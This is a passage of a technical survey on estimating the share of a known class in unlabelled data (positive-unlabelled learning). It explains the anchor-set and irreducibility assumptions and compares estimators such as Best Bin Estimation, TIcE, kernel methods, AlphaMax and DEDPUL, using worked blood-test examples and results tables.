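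Garg, Wu and colleagues built a test that separates the two ideas. They drew the known class from handwritten digits 0 to 7 and the other class from digits 3 to 9. No image appeared in both classes, barring duplicates in the collection, but an image of any digit from 3 to 7 could belong to either. The averaging estimator was off by about 0.20 from the true share of 0.5, compared with 0.08 when the classes shared no digits.

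A large neural network can memorise which training images had labels. It then gives labelled examples outputs near 1 and unlabelled ones outputs near 0. The no-overlap assumption is about the known class and everything else, so this separation is wrong: the unlabelled set also contains known examples, which a correct classifier could not tell from the labelled ones. If the memorised outputs give a = 1, the formula returns a share of zero. Averaging over held-out examples avoids this but does not make the outputs correct probabilities. Garg, Wu and colleagues found that, as training continued, estimates grew substantially worse for every method they compared except their own, which keeps removing likely known examples from the unlabelled training set.

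*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) gives a result that helps to expose memorisation. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random labelled example scores higher than a random unlabelled one, counting ties as half. With probability κ∗ the unlabelled example also belongs to the known class, and then either example is equally likely to score higher. The area therefore cannot exceed 1 − κ∗/2 on new data, however good the classifier is. If the known class's share is 0.4, the limit is 0.8, so an area of 1.00 on the training data must come from memorisation. Conversely, an area of A on new data means that the share is at most 2(1 − A), apart from sampling error. If a network reaches 0.78 on held-out examples, for instance, the known class makes up at most 44% of the test data, whether or not the classes overlap.

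## Anchor sets and positive subdomains

Many diseases share most of their symptoms but still have one sign that nothing else produces. The anchor set assumption requires no more than this. An anchor set is a region A of inputs where the known class has positive probability and everything else in the test data has none, so H(A) > 0 and G(A) = 0. Outside A, the classes may overlap to any extent. The fraction of the test data that falls in A is F(A) = κ∗H(A) + (1 − κ∗)G(A). The last term is zero, so

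F(A)/H(A) = κ∗.

The blood test has no anchor set when the true share is 0.4, so suppose the hospital adds a test for an antibody found in a tenth of patients with the known disease and in nobody else. If 40 of the 1,000 test patients have the antibody, then F(A) = 0.04 and H(A) = 0.1, so the share is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. This result doesn't depend on how symptoms overlap among the other 960 patients. The no-overlap assumption is the extreme case where the anchor set contains the whole known class.

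One cannot confirm from the data that an anchor set exists, so the assumption must rest on knowledge of the subject. Blanchard and colleagues consider a two-sided version reasonable in many classification problems, where each class has some patterns that nobody could confuse with the other's.

Researchers still use the anchor-set assumption. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, study bird photographs whose labelled set contains no waterbirds on water. Among the unlabelled photographs with water backgrounds, landbirds are the known class and waterbirds the novel one. Ying and colleagues assume that an anchor set exists, meaning that some photographs of landbirds on water could not show a waterbird, and they call this condition necessary for identifying the shares. Their own simulations show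 that it is sufficient but not necessary. They draw every group from a normal distribution, which has positive density everywhere, so there is no anchor set, but the shares are still identifiable.

### One idea under several names

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, chose the name "anchor set" because the condition resembles one on "anchor words" in topic modelling, which are words that only one topic uses. Under their definition, an anchor set can have any shape, as long as it belongs to the family of regions under consideration.

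In their survey, Bekker and Davis treat "anchor set" and "positive subdomain" as the same thing and limit both to regions described by fixing the values of some features, such as "fever and no cough". Liu and colleagues list the positive subdomain assumption as weaker than the anchor set assumption, and cite Ramaswamy and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Guan and Tibshirani for the weaker version. The two rankings mostly agree despite the different names, because Bekker and Davis also rank Ramaswamy and colleagues' condition as weaker but call it "positive function".

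| What must exist | Names in use |
|---|---|
| A pure region described by fixing some features | "Positive subdomain" or "anchor set" (Bekker and Davis) |
| A pure region of any shape | "Anchor set" (Ramaswamy and colleagues) |
| A function that is low on everything else and higher on the known class | "Separability" (Ramaswamy and colleagues), "positive function" (Bekker and Davis), "positive subdomain" (Liu and colleagues) |

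If every feature has finitely many values, a positive subdomain exists whenever an anchor set does. Any anchor set contains at least one complete combination of values that the known class produces, and fixing every feature to those values gives a positive subdomain. The largest positive subdomain can be much smaller than the largest anchor set, though. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no symptoms, the known disease produces all 1,024 combinations equally often, and other conditions produce every combination with an odd number of symptoms and no others. The combinations with an even number of symptoms then form an anchor set that covers half of the known class. Any region that leaves a symptom unspecified includes combinations with an odd number of symptoms, so the largest positive subdomain is a single combination, which covers about 0.1% of the class.

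The separating function is a softer version of a region. Ramaswamy and colleagues require a function u, from some chosen class of functions, for which

average of u over G ≤ lowest value of u + β ≤ average of u over H − α.

The margin is α > 0 and the tolerance is β. When β = 0, the two conditions are equivalent. In that case, u takes its lowest value on everything outside the known class, so the inputs where u is higher form an anchor set. Conversely, a function equal to 1 on an anchor set A and 0 elsewhere has tolerance 0 and margin H(A).

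A positive tolerance makes the condition much weaker. In the blood test, let u be 1 for a low result and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.1 over other patients and 0.5 over patients with the known disease, so the condition holds with β = 0.1 and α = 0.4, although there is no anchor set. Shift u so that its lowest value is zero. The average of u over F divided by its average over H then plays the role of F(A)/H(A), and it exceeds the true share by at most

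(1 − κ∗) β/(α + β).

In this example, the gap between the true share of 0.4 and the limit of 0.52 is 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12, the same as before. A positive tolerance therefore identifies the share only if other functions can make β/α arbitrarily small, which amounts to irreducibility when the class of functions is rich enough.

### Scott's rate of convergence

An analyst who knows an anchor set in advance needs only two counts to estimate κ∗, but the anchor set is usually unknown. The ratio F(S)/H(S) is at least κ∗ for every region S and equals κ∗ when S is an anchor set, so the estimators below all search for low ratios, directly or indirectly.

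The general estimator of the maximal proportion has no guaranteed rate of convergence over all distributions. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, proved a rate under an added assumption, and the 2016 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, with Scott as a co-author, gives the details. The added assumption is that the support of H is not contained in the support of G, so the known class can produce some inputs that are clearly outside the range of everything else. The estimator takes a family of regions and computes for each one

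[F̂(S) + ε₁] / [Ĥ(S) − ε₀],

where F̂(S) and Ĥ(S) are the observed fractions of test and labelled examples in S. The margins ε₁ and ε₀ are large enough to cover the sampling error in every region of the family at once. The estimate is the lowest of these adjusted ratios.

With high probability, no adjusted ratio is below κ∗, so the estimate, which is the lowest of these ratios, is not below it either. If the family includes an anchor set, the adjusted ratio there exceeds κ∗ by at most an amount proportional to the margins, and the estimate can be no higher than that ratio. With n examples of each kind, the margins shrink in proportion to √(log n / n), so the estimate's error shrinks at least that fast. Later papers usually drop the logarithm and quote 1/√n. The family of all balls is sufficient, because any point clearly outside the support of G has a ball around it that has zero probability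 under G.

The rate is asymptotic, and the margins are very wide at ordinary sample sizes. With ten features, balls as the candidate sets, and 1,000 examples of each kind, the published formula gives a margin of about 0.87. The denominator for an anchor set containing half of the known class is then negative, so the estimator excludes that set. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18 million examples of each kind.

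Computing time is an even bigger obstacle. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, a direct search over balls takes time on the order of Nᵈ, where N is the number of examples and d the number of features. For 2,000 examples with ten features, Nᵈ is about 10³³. Scott's practical implementation instead trains a classifier and looks for the lowest slope among the lines joining points on its ROC curve to the curve's right-hand end. Garg, Wu and colleagues point out that this shortcut has no guarantee.

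### Testing candidate shares with a kernel

Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid the search over regions by testing candidate shares. For each candidate, they subtract that share of the known class from the test data and check whether the remainder could be a valid distribution. In the blood test, a candidate of 0.6 leaves 400 patients, with −40 low results, 120 medium and 320 high, which is impossible because a count can't be negative. A candidate of 0.5 leaves 10, 150 and 340, which is possible. The distance from the remainder to the nearest valid distribution is zero for candidates up to the maximal proportion and grows beyond it.

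With continuous data, hardly any input occurs twice, so the method cannot look for negative counts one input at a time. Instead, it represents each distribution by its kernel mean embedding, which is the average of smooth bumps placed on every example. The remainder then consists of positive bumps on test examples and negative bumps on labelled ones. A quadratic program finds the non-negative weights on all the examples that give the valid distribution closest to this remainder.

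In a finite sample, the distance rises slightly even below the true share, so the algorithm looks for the point where it starts to rise steeply. It searches over λ = 1/(1 − κ) from 1 to 10, halving the interval until it is shorter than 0.04. This takes eight steps, each with two quadratic programs. Since λ = 10 corresponds to a share of 0.9, the published version cannot return a higher estimate. The method also stores a number for every pair of examples, or 10 billion numbers for 100,000 examples.

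If a function in the kernel's class satisfies the separability condition with zero tolerance, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof for the steepness rule requires a threshold in a range that depends on the margin and the true share, and the analyst knows neither. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore give two rules of thumb for choosing the threshold, and the resulting variants are called KM1 and KM2.

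A tolerance of zero is also usually impossible with the popular Gaussian kernel, because its functions are too smooth to stay perfectly flat across one region and then rise in another. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that if an anchor set exists, the tolerance can be made as small as desired relative to the margin. The estimate still converges to the true share, but they cannot give a specific rate.

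The method did as well as or better than the alternatives on five of six standard data sets, each with between 400 and 3,200 examples. It did worse on the sixth, which was about mushrooms.

### Searching with a decision tree

*Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) presents TIcE, a method that searches for positive subdomains with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data on one feature at a time. TIcE looks for regions with a high fraction of labelled examples. Suppose the hospital pools 1,000 labelled patients with its 1,000 test patients. The antibody region contains 100 of the labelled patients and 40 of the test patients, so its labelled fraction is 100/140 = 0.714. This is the constant a that Elkan and Noto's classifier would output if there were no overlap, and the same formula converts it to a share of 0.4. Apart from chance variation,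 any region that also contains other patients has a lower labelled fraction.

When a method searches many regions, chance alone can make its estimate of the known class's share much too low. Suppose the test data contain only the known class, so the true share is 1, and a tree divides the 2,000 pooled patients into 100 groups of 20. About half of each group should be labelled, but the probability that at least one group has 15 or more labelled patients is about 88%. Such a group would give an estimated share of at most a third, so at least two thirds of the test patients would seem to have a new disease when none of them do.

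TIcE deals with this by building the tree on a fifth of the data and calculating the labelled fractions on the other four fifths. A group whose labelled fraction was high by chance in the first part is no more likely than any other to get a high fraction by chance in the second. TIcE repeats this five times, building the tree on a different fifth each time, and averages the results.

It also subtracts a margin from each labelled fraction:

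labelled fraction − √[a(1 − a)(1 − δ)/(δT)],

where T is the number of examples in the region, δ is the permitted probability of error and a is a preliminary estimate. In each round, TIcE keeps the highest result over all the regions it visits. Bekker and Davis acknowledge that taking the highest one breaks the guarantee. Each lower limit holds with probability 1 − δ, but the probability that they all hold is smaller. They could have kept the guarantee by choosing one region from the search data, but in their experiments this was never more accurate and often less so. TIcE is therefore an estimator built out of valid limits, without a guarantee or a rate of its own.

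The margin can be large. For the antibody region, the settings Bekker and Davis recommend give a deduction of about 0.12. This lowers the labelled fraction from 0.714 to 0.60 and raises the estimated share from 0.40 to about 0.68. With 100 times as much data, the same calculation gives a share of about 0.46.

TIcE's main advantage is speed. With a fixed limit on the number of splits, its computing time is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. On 11 data sets, it averaged 0.76 milliseconds per example, compared with 47 for the kernel method. Its average error was 0.09, about the same as KM2's 0.10, but KM2's errors varied twice as much and were large when few examples had labels. On the same data, the average error was 0.27 for Elkan and Noto's method and 0.29 for du Plessis and Sugiyama's partial matching. Both methods assume no overlap, so the weaker assumption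 seems to have improved accuracy on these data sets.

### Best Bin Estimation

A tree that fixes feature values is of little use for photographs, because no single pixel distinguishes a dog from a cat. Garg, Wu and colleagues instead use a classifier to define the regions. They train it to tell labelled examples of the known class from unlabelled ones, so inputs that look like the known class get high scores. The inputs that score at least some threshold t form a top bin. If a top bin contains a positive fraction of the known class and nothing else, it is an anchor set, and they say the classifier has a pure top bin.

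Best Bin Estimation uses n labelled and m test examples held out from training. Let Ĥ(t) and F̂(t) be the fractions of these with scores of at least t. The method chooses the threshold t̂ that minimises

F̂(t)/Ĥ(t) + [(1 + γ)/Ĥ(t)] × [√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n))],

and reports F̂(t̂)/Ĥ(t̂) as the share. Here δ is the permitted probability of error and γ is a small positive constant that the proof needs.

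The second term is a confidence penalty that the method uses to choose a bin but does not add to the reported share. The two square roots bound the sampling error in F̂ and Ĥ at all thresholds at once. Covering every threshold makes the bound only slightly larger because the bins are nested, unlike the leaves of a tree or balls in ten dimensions. Dividing by Ĥ(t) makes the penalty large for small bins, where a few examples can change the ratio a lot.

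As an example, take 1,000 held-out examples of each kind, a true share of 0.4, δ = 0.1 and a γ close to zero. Suppose four of the possible bins look like this:

| Known class in the bin | Test data in the bin | Ratio | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.20 | 8.59 | 8.79 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 21.5% | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The smallest bin has the lowest ratio, but only because it contains two test examples instead of the expected four. Without a penalty, the method would report a share of 0.20, but the penalty makes it select the 50% bin and report 0.43. The 10% bin is pure and gives exactly 0.40, but the method would select it over the 50% bin only with more than about 500,000 examples of each kind.

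Garg, Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the lowest ratio over all thresholds by at most a constant times

[√(ln(4/δ)/m) + √(ln(4/δ)/n)] / H(t∗),

where t∗ is the threshold with the lowest ratio and H(t∗) is the fraction of the known class above it. The samples must also be large enough for the size of that bin. If the top bin is pure, the lowest ratio is the true share, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The classifier's scores do not have to be correct probabilities, because only their order matters. The theorem does not establish when training will produce a pure top bin, and Garg, Wu and colleagues leave that to future work.

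The method only requires training the classifier and sorting the held-out scores, so it is practical for large networks. The 2022 paper on open set label shift uses it as one step of PULSE, its method for several known classes.

### The 2021 experiments

Garg, Wu and colleagues also proposed an alternating procedure, (TED)ⁿ. It estimates the share with Best Bin Estimation, removes that fraction of the unlabelled training examples, starting with those that look most like the known class, and trains the classifier for another round on the rest. With a better estimate, the procedure removes the right number of examples, which makes the next classifier's top bin purer.

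They tested the methods on image collections and film reviews. The table shows the average absolute errors when the true share was 0.5.

| Task | (TED)ⁿ | Best Bin alone | Elkan and Noto | KM2 | TIcE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 |
| Handwritten digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
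| Handwritten digits 1 against 7 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Positive against negative film reviews | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.120 | – | – |

The CIFAR-10 rows use a ResNet, a network designed for images. KM2 and TIcE do not use a classifier, so they received each image compressed to 50 numbers. They were competitive on handwritten digits but not on photographs.

The figures for Best Bin alone and for Elkan and Noto are optimistic, because Garg, Wu and colleagues used true labels, which a real analyst would not have, to decide when training should have stopped. (TED)ⁿ did not use true labels this way and still had the lowest error of the five methods in nearly every comparison. However, it needs a reasonably good classifier. With a simple fully connected network on the first CIFAR-10 task, its error rose to 0.225, compared with 0.177 for Best Bin alone. If the first few estimates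 are poor, the procedure discards the wrong examples and then trains on the rest.

A true share of 0.5 is also a fairly easy setting, because an impure bin matters more when the known class is rare.

### An anchor set that is too small or in the wrong place

An anchor set can be too small to help. If the antibody occurs in 1% of patients with the known disease instead of 10%, the hospital can expect 10 labelled and 4 test patients to have it. The standard error of the estimated share is then about 0.24, compared with 0.07 for the more common antibody. Reducing it to 0.02 would take roughly 140,000 labelled and 140,000 test patients, compared with 13,000 of each. These figures assume that the hospital already knows which region to use. If it has to search for one, Best Bin Estimation chooses a larger bin instead, which may include patients without the known disease.

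A large anchor set may also be in the wrong place in the classifier's ranking. Suppose the score simply rises with the level of some marker in the blood:

| Marker level | Known disease | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10% | 10% |
| High | 50% | 0% |
| Lower | 40% | 90% |

The range of high but not very high levels is an anchor set that contains half of the known class. If the true share is 0.4, 20% of the test patients are in it, and 0.20/0.50 gives the correct share. But every top bin that includes these patients also includes those with very high levels. The best available bin contains both groups and gives a ratio of 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. More data will not correct this error as long as the ranking stays the same. A decision tree or a more flexible classifier could isolate the middle group.

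The best possible classifier would rank the anchor set first, because f/h is lowest there. But Garg, Wu and colleagues show that a model class can contain a perfect classifier for separating the known class from the novel one without containing the best classifier for separating labelled examples from unlabelled ones. Training on the second task can therefore produce a bad ranking, even with a model class that would do well on the first. Memorisation during long training can also spoil a good ranking.

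### Regions that are nearly pure

In practice, a top bin is more likely to be nearly pure than completely pure. As with single inputs, the ratio in any region A is

F(A)/H(A) = κ∗ + (1 − κ∗) G(A)/H(A).

If the rest of the data has a tenth of the known class's density in region A, then G(A)/H(A) = 0.1, and the estimate for a true share of 0.4 is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. For a true share of 0.04, the estimate is 0.136, more than three times the true value. Garg, Wu and colleagues' theorem includes this error as a separate term, which for a fixed bin does not shrink as the samples grow.

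The estimate also equals the true share divided by the bin's purity, the fraction of its test examples that belong to the known class. The bin is 0.40/0.46 = 87% pure at a true share of 0.4, but only 29% pure at 0.04. An analyst who knew the purity could multiply the estimate by it to recover the true share, and some methods try to get the purity from outside knowledge.

For some distributions, every bin is impure, but the impurity becomes negligible far enough into the tail. Liu and colleagues point out that normal distributions do not satisfy separability conditions. Suppose a marker is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 2 in patients with the known disease and mean 0 in everyone else, and the known disease's true share is 0.4. Levels above 2 occur in 50% of patients with the known disease and 2.3% of the others, which gives an estimate of 0.43. Using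 levels above 3 gives 0.405, but only 16% of patients with the known disease have levels that high.

With 1,000 examples of each kind and no sampling error, Best Bin Estimation would choose a threshold near 1.6 and return 0.45. With 100,000, the threshold would be about 2.4 and the estimate 0.42. The estimate approaches 0.4 as the samples grow, even though members of the other group can have any level of the marker.

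## Irreducibility

If a blood marker has a normal distribution in both groups of patients, no anchor set exists, yet the estimated share still approaches the true one as the threshold rises. Irreducibility is the assumption that covers such cases. G is irreducible with respect to H if no γ above zero and no distribution Q satisfy

G = γH + (1 − γ)Q.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced the condition in 2010 and called such a G a "proper novelty distribution". By 2016, Blanchard and colleagues were using the name "irreducible".

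Irreducibility allows other patients to have every result that the known disease can produce. It only rules out a fixed fraction of them having results that follow exactly the known disease's distribution. In the blood test with a true share of 0.4, the 600 other patients violate it because they can be split into two groups. One has 120 patients with 60 low, 36 medium and 24 high results, which are the known disease's proportions, and the other has 480 patients with no low, 144 medium and 336 high results.

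### Why only one share satisfies it

Suppose the test data have one explanation with share κ and remainder G, and another with a larger share κ′ and remainder G′:

κH + (1 − κ)G = κ′H + (1 − κ′)G′.

Subtracting κH from both sides and dividing by 1 − κ gives

G = [(κ′ − κ)/(1 − κ)]H + [(1 − κ′)/(1 − κ)]G′.

The two weights add up to one and the first is positive, so G contains a share of H and is not irreducible. In the blood test, κ = 0.4 and κ′ = 0.52, so the weight of H in G is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, which corresponds to the 120 patients out of 600.

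An explanation with an irreducible remainder must therefore have the largest share of all explanations. This share is unique and equals the maximal proportion κ(F|H).

### A ratio that approaches zero without reaching it

An anchor set guarantees irreducibility. If G contained a share γ of H, it would give any region A a probability of at least γH(A). An anchor set A has G(A) = 0 and H(A) > 0, so γ must be zero.

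With finitely many possible inputs, the converse also holds. Irreducibility means that the lowest value of g/h is zero. At least one input must have that value, and that input is an anchor set on its own.

With infinitely many inputs, g/h can approach zero without ever reaching it. For the marker from the previous section, with mean 0 in other patients, mean 2 in the known disease and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups,

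g(x)/h(x) = exp(2 − 2x),

which is 0.14 at a level of 2 and 0.0025 at a level of 4. It keeps falling towards zero, so G is irreducible with respect to H, but no level belongs to the known disease alone. The same is true of any two normal distributions with equal variances and different means. Counts can behave this way too. If the number of skin lesions follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 in other patients and mean 2 in the known disease, each additional lesion halves g/h.

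### Searching ever richer families of regions

Scott's rate of convergence needs only one family of regions, such as all balls. Without an anchor set, the regions with the lowest ratios might have any shape, so Blanchard and colleagues built their 2010 estimator on an infinite sequence of families that can together approximate every region.

For each region S, the estimator computes the adjusted ratio from the previous section, [F̂(S) + ε₁]/[Ĥ(S) − ε₀]. The margins depend on the family's VC dimension V, the largest number of points that its regions can divide in every possible way. For n examples and a permitted probability of error δ, the margin is

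ε = 3√{[V ln(n + 1) + ln(2/δ)]/n}.

The kth family uses δ/k² in place of δ. These values add up to less than 2δ, so the margins are likely to hold for all families at once. The estimate is the lowest adjusted ratio across all families.

This estimator is universally consistent, meaning it converges to κ(F|H) for every possible F and H. The margins make it unlikely that any adjusted ratio falls below κ(F|H). The estimate also comes down to κ(F|H) as the samples grow. Some region has a true ratio within 0.01 of κ(F|H), and one of the families contains a close approximation to that region. The margins for that family shrink to zero, so the adjusted ratio there is eventually at most about 0.01 above κ(F|H), and the estimate can be no higher. The same argument works for any smaller tolerance. Under irreducibility, κ(F|H) is the true share.

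Convergence with probability one in the 2010 theorem also requires that neither sample grow exponentially faster than the other, a condition Blanchard and colleagues added later. Convergence in probability, which is slightly weaker, does not require this condition.

Consistency helps little at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose the marker has means 0 and 2, the true share is 0.4, and the estimator uses only the simplest family, levels above some threshold, which has V = 1. With 1,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1/1,000, the margin is 0.36. Every adjusted ratio is then above 1, so the estimator rules out nothing. With a million examples of each kind and δ = 1/1,000,000, it returns about 0.47.

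For richer families, the minimum is hard to search for. Garg and colleagues call the estimator "computationally infeasible", and *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* also finds that it yields no practical algorithm. The adjusted ratio jumps whenever an example enters or leaves a region, so a program cannot follow a smooth slope to the minimum and may have to compare every way the family can divide the examples. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the margin reaches 1 at a VC dimension of about 15, which rules out the richest families, but a family with a VC dimension of 14 can still divide the 2,000 examples in up to about 10³⁵ ways.

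### An average error of one sixth

No estimator of κ(F|H) has a guaranteed rate of convergence over all distributions. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, then for any estimator and any sample sizes, some distributions that satisfy irreducibility give an average error of at least 1/6.

The proof uses the earlier result that no useful lower limit on the known share is valid for every distribution. Suppose an estimator's average error were below 1/6 for every distribution. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches three times its average at most a third of the time, so the error would reach 1/2 at most a third of the time. Subtracting 1/2 from the estimate would then give a lower limit on the known share with at least two-thirds confidence. By the same inequality, the error would be below 1/3 at least half of the time. If every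 test example belonged to the known class, the estimate would therefore be above 2/3, and the limit above 1/6, at least half of the time. This would make the lower limit useful, contradicting the earlier result.

The worst-case distributions can change with the sample size. A consistent estimator converges for any fixed F and H, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

### ROC slopes

Practical methods replace the search over regions with the scores of a classifier trained to separate labelled examples from test examples, so their consistency depends on the classifier. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* proves that replacing inputs by scores can raise the maximal proportion but never lower it, because regions of scores correspond to only some regions of inputs. Ivanov (2019), in *DEDPUL*, proves that the maximal proportion stays the same if inputs with equal scores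 also have equal density ratios, even if the scores are not correct probabilities. The best possible classifier meets this condition, but an analyst can't check whether a trained one does.

One of these methods is Scott's search for the lowest slope on the classifier's ROC curve. Blanchard and colleagues trained the classifier on a fifth of each sample and calculated the slopes on the rest. They replaced the VC margins with exact binomial confidence limits, which are much tighter.

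They tested the method on mislabeled data, in which each of two samples contained a share of the other class. Two of the four settings used simulated waveforms, whose classes overlap so much that even the best classifier mislabels about 10%. The other two used handwritten 3s and 8s. The eight estimated shares were off by 0.014 on average and by 0.033 at most. A competing method that estimates the shares from the highest and lowest class probabilities was off by 0.085 on average, although other researchers had reported better results for it with different classifiers.

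The faster, more accurate method lacks both 2010 guarantees, that the estimate is unlikely to be too low and that it converges. Each confidence limit is valid only for one threshold chosen in advance. Garg and colleagues write that the behaviour of ROC methods is not clearly understood when the classifier is imperfect.

### AlphaMax

AlphaMax, the method from *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, measures how well each candidate share fits the data. It sorts the scores into bins and assigns part of each bin's test examples to the known class. The parts must add up to the candidate share and resemble the labelled examples as closely as possible.

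The three blood test results can serve as bins. For a candidate share of 0.4, AlphaMax would take 77% of the low results, 40% of the medium ones and 18% of the high ones, which reproduces the known disease's distribution perfectly. A share of 0.52 takes all 260 low results and still fits perfectly. A share of 0.6 would need 300 low results, so the fit gets worse. If we plot the fit against the candidate share, the curve is flat up to κ(F|H) and falls after that.

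The bend is less clear with real data. AlphaMax calculates the fit for 99 candidates from 0.01 to 0.99, smooths the curve and looks for a large change of slope at a point where the fit is still good. The paper does not prove that this point converges to κ(F|H). It lists better ways to find the bend as future work and suggests that practitioners with a single data set might prefer to judge the plot by eye. AlphaMax had a lower average error than Elkan and Noto's method and a Gaussian mixture model on ten of twelve real data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on eight.

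### DEDPUL

Ivanov's method, DEDPUL, estimates the density of the scores in each sample and uses these densities to estimate r = h/f for every test example. It starts with a share of 1 and calculates each test example's probability of belonging to the known class as the share times r, capped at 1. The average of these probabilities becomes the new share, and the calculation repeats until the share stops changing.

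In the blood test, r is 1.92 for low results, 1 for medium and 0.45 for high. The share falls from 1 to 0.76, 0.64 and 0.58, and converges to 0.52. The calculation would stay at any share up to κ(F|H), because at such a share no probability exceeds 1 and the probabilities average to the share itself. Because it starts from 1, it converges to the highest of these shares, κ(F|H).

Small errors in the densities can make the estimate collapse to zero. The true values of r average exactly 1 over the test distribution. If the estimated values average slightly less than 1, every step lowers the share, so no positive share is stable. DEDPUL then switches to another rule and picks the share at which the gap between the share and the average probability starts to widen most sharply. Ivanov describes the collapse as the less frequent case and does not know what distinguishes the data sets where it happens,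 but Garg and colleagues write that it happens often.

DEDPUL also smooths the estimated ratios before using them. The estimated shares became much less accurate when Ivanov either removed this smoothing or replaced the repeated averaging with a low quantile of f/h. The theory covers only exact densities, so these steps have experimental support but no theoretical guarantee.

A smoothing step in DEDPUL can cause an error even when the densities are exact. The step prevents r from falling as the score rises among examples with above-average scores. In the previous section's example, the anchor set was at high but not very high marker levels, and the score rose with the level. If both the high and very high ranges have above-average scores, the smoothing changes DEDPUL's estimate from the correct 0.40 to 0.50, the same as the estimate from the best top bin. AlphaMax does not have this step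 and could find 0.40.

Garg and colleagues compared both methods with Best Bin Estimation, using the same classifier for all three. The table shows the average absolute errors when the true share is 0.5. As in the earlier results for Best Bin alone, they used true labels to decide when training should have stopped.

| Task | Best Bin alone | DEDPUL | AlphaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.125 |
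| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.17 |
| Handwritten digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.090 |
| Handwritten digits 1 against 7 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.075 |
| Positive against negative film reviews | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

DEDPUL was about as accurate as Best Bin Estimation, even though only Best Bin Estimation has a convergence theorem.

### The price of having no anchor set

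Without an anchor set, an analyst has to go further into a tail to find nearly pure regions, and fewer examples remain there. How much this worsens the estimate depends on how far apart the classes are.

With marker means of 0 and 2, the error is small. For levels above 3, which 16% of patients with the known disease still have, G/H is only 0.0085, so a true share of 0.4 gives the estimate of 0.405 found earlier.

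If the mean in the known disease is only 0.5, even levels above 4 are far from pure. They occur in 0.02% of patients with the known disease and 0.003% of other patients, so G/H is 0.136 and the estimate is 0.48. With 100,000 examples of each kind, only about 23 labelled patients and 11 test patients would exceed 4, and the standard error would be about 0.18. With ten billion labelled examples, the analyst could raise the threshold until only one example was likely to exceed it, but G/H would still be 0.034 and the estimate would be 0.42 before any sampling error.

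More generally, if the means are d standard deviations apart, g/h falls in proportion to exp(−dx) as the level x rises. The number of known examples above x falls much faster, roughly in proportion to exp(−(x − d)²/2), so with n examples the highest usable threshold is about √(2 ln n) above the known class's mean. The error of a method that relies on counts in the tail then shrinks no faster than about exp(−d√(2 ln n)). This is slower than any negative power of n, so the method cannot achieve the 1/√n rate that an anchor set would allow.

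### A novel class with a wider spread

Irreducibility can fail even for two normal distributions. Suppose the marker has mean 0 in both groups, with variance 1 in the known disease and variance 4 in everyone else, and the true share is 0.3. Then

g(x)/h(x) = ½ exp(3x²/8),

which is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5. G therefore contains a share of 0.5 of H, and the estimate converges to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The novel class really makes up 70% of the test data, but the analyst would report 35%. Even a patient with a marker level of exactly 0 has only a 0.3/0.65 = 46% chance of having the known disease.

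If we swap the distributions, so that the known disease has variance 4 and everyone else has variance 1, the ratio becomes 2 exp(−3x²/8). This approaches zero in both tails, so irreducibility holds and the estimate converges to the true share of 0.3. Levels above 4 or below −4 occur in 4.6% of patients with the known disease and 0.006% of the others, so that region alone gives an estimate of 0.301.

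G can therefore be irreducible with respect to H even if H is not irreducible with respect to G. For univariate normal distributions, G is irreducible with respect to H if H has the larger variance, or if the variances are equal and the means differ. One sentence in the 2016 paper by Blanchard and colleagues reverses the variance condition, but their worked example uses the correct one.

The unfavourable direction may be more common in practice, because the novel class can combine several unseen diseases and so may well have a wider spread than a single known disease. But the resulting error shrinks quickly as the means move apart. If the known disease has mean 0 and variance 1 and everyone else has mean m and variance 4, the lowest value of g/h is ½ exp(−m²/6). Increasing m from 0 to 4 reduces this value from 0.5 to 0.035, and the estimate from 0.65 to 0.32.

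Equal spreads and different means are not always enough either. Ivanov gives an example with Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal ones. The known class is centred at 0 and the other class at 2. Throughout the half of the known class below 0, g/h stays at its minimum, exp(−2) = 0.135. With a true share of 0.5, the maximal proportion is 0.568. Ivanov therefore names the maximal proportion as DEDPUL's target and judges its results on simulated data against that value instead of the true share.

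### A weaker assumption without a rate

Irreducibility is a better assumption than an anchor set for identifying the share. An anchor set is just one way to make G irreducible, so requiring one would exclude cases, such as the normal marker, where estimators of κ(F|H) still converge to the true share.

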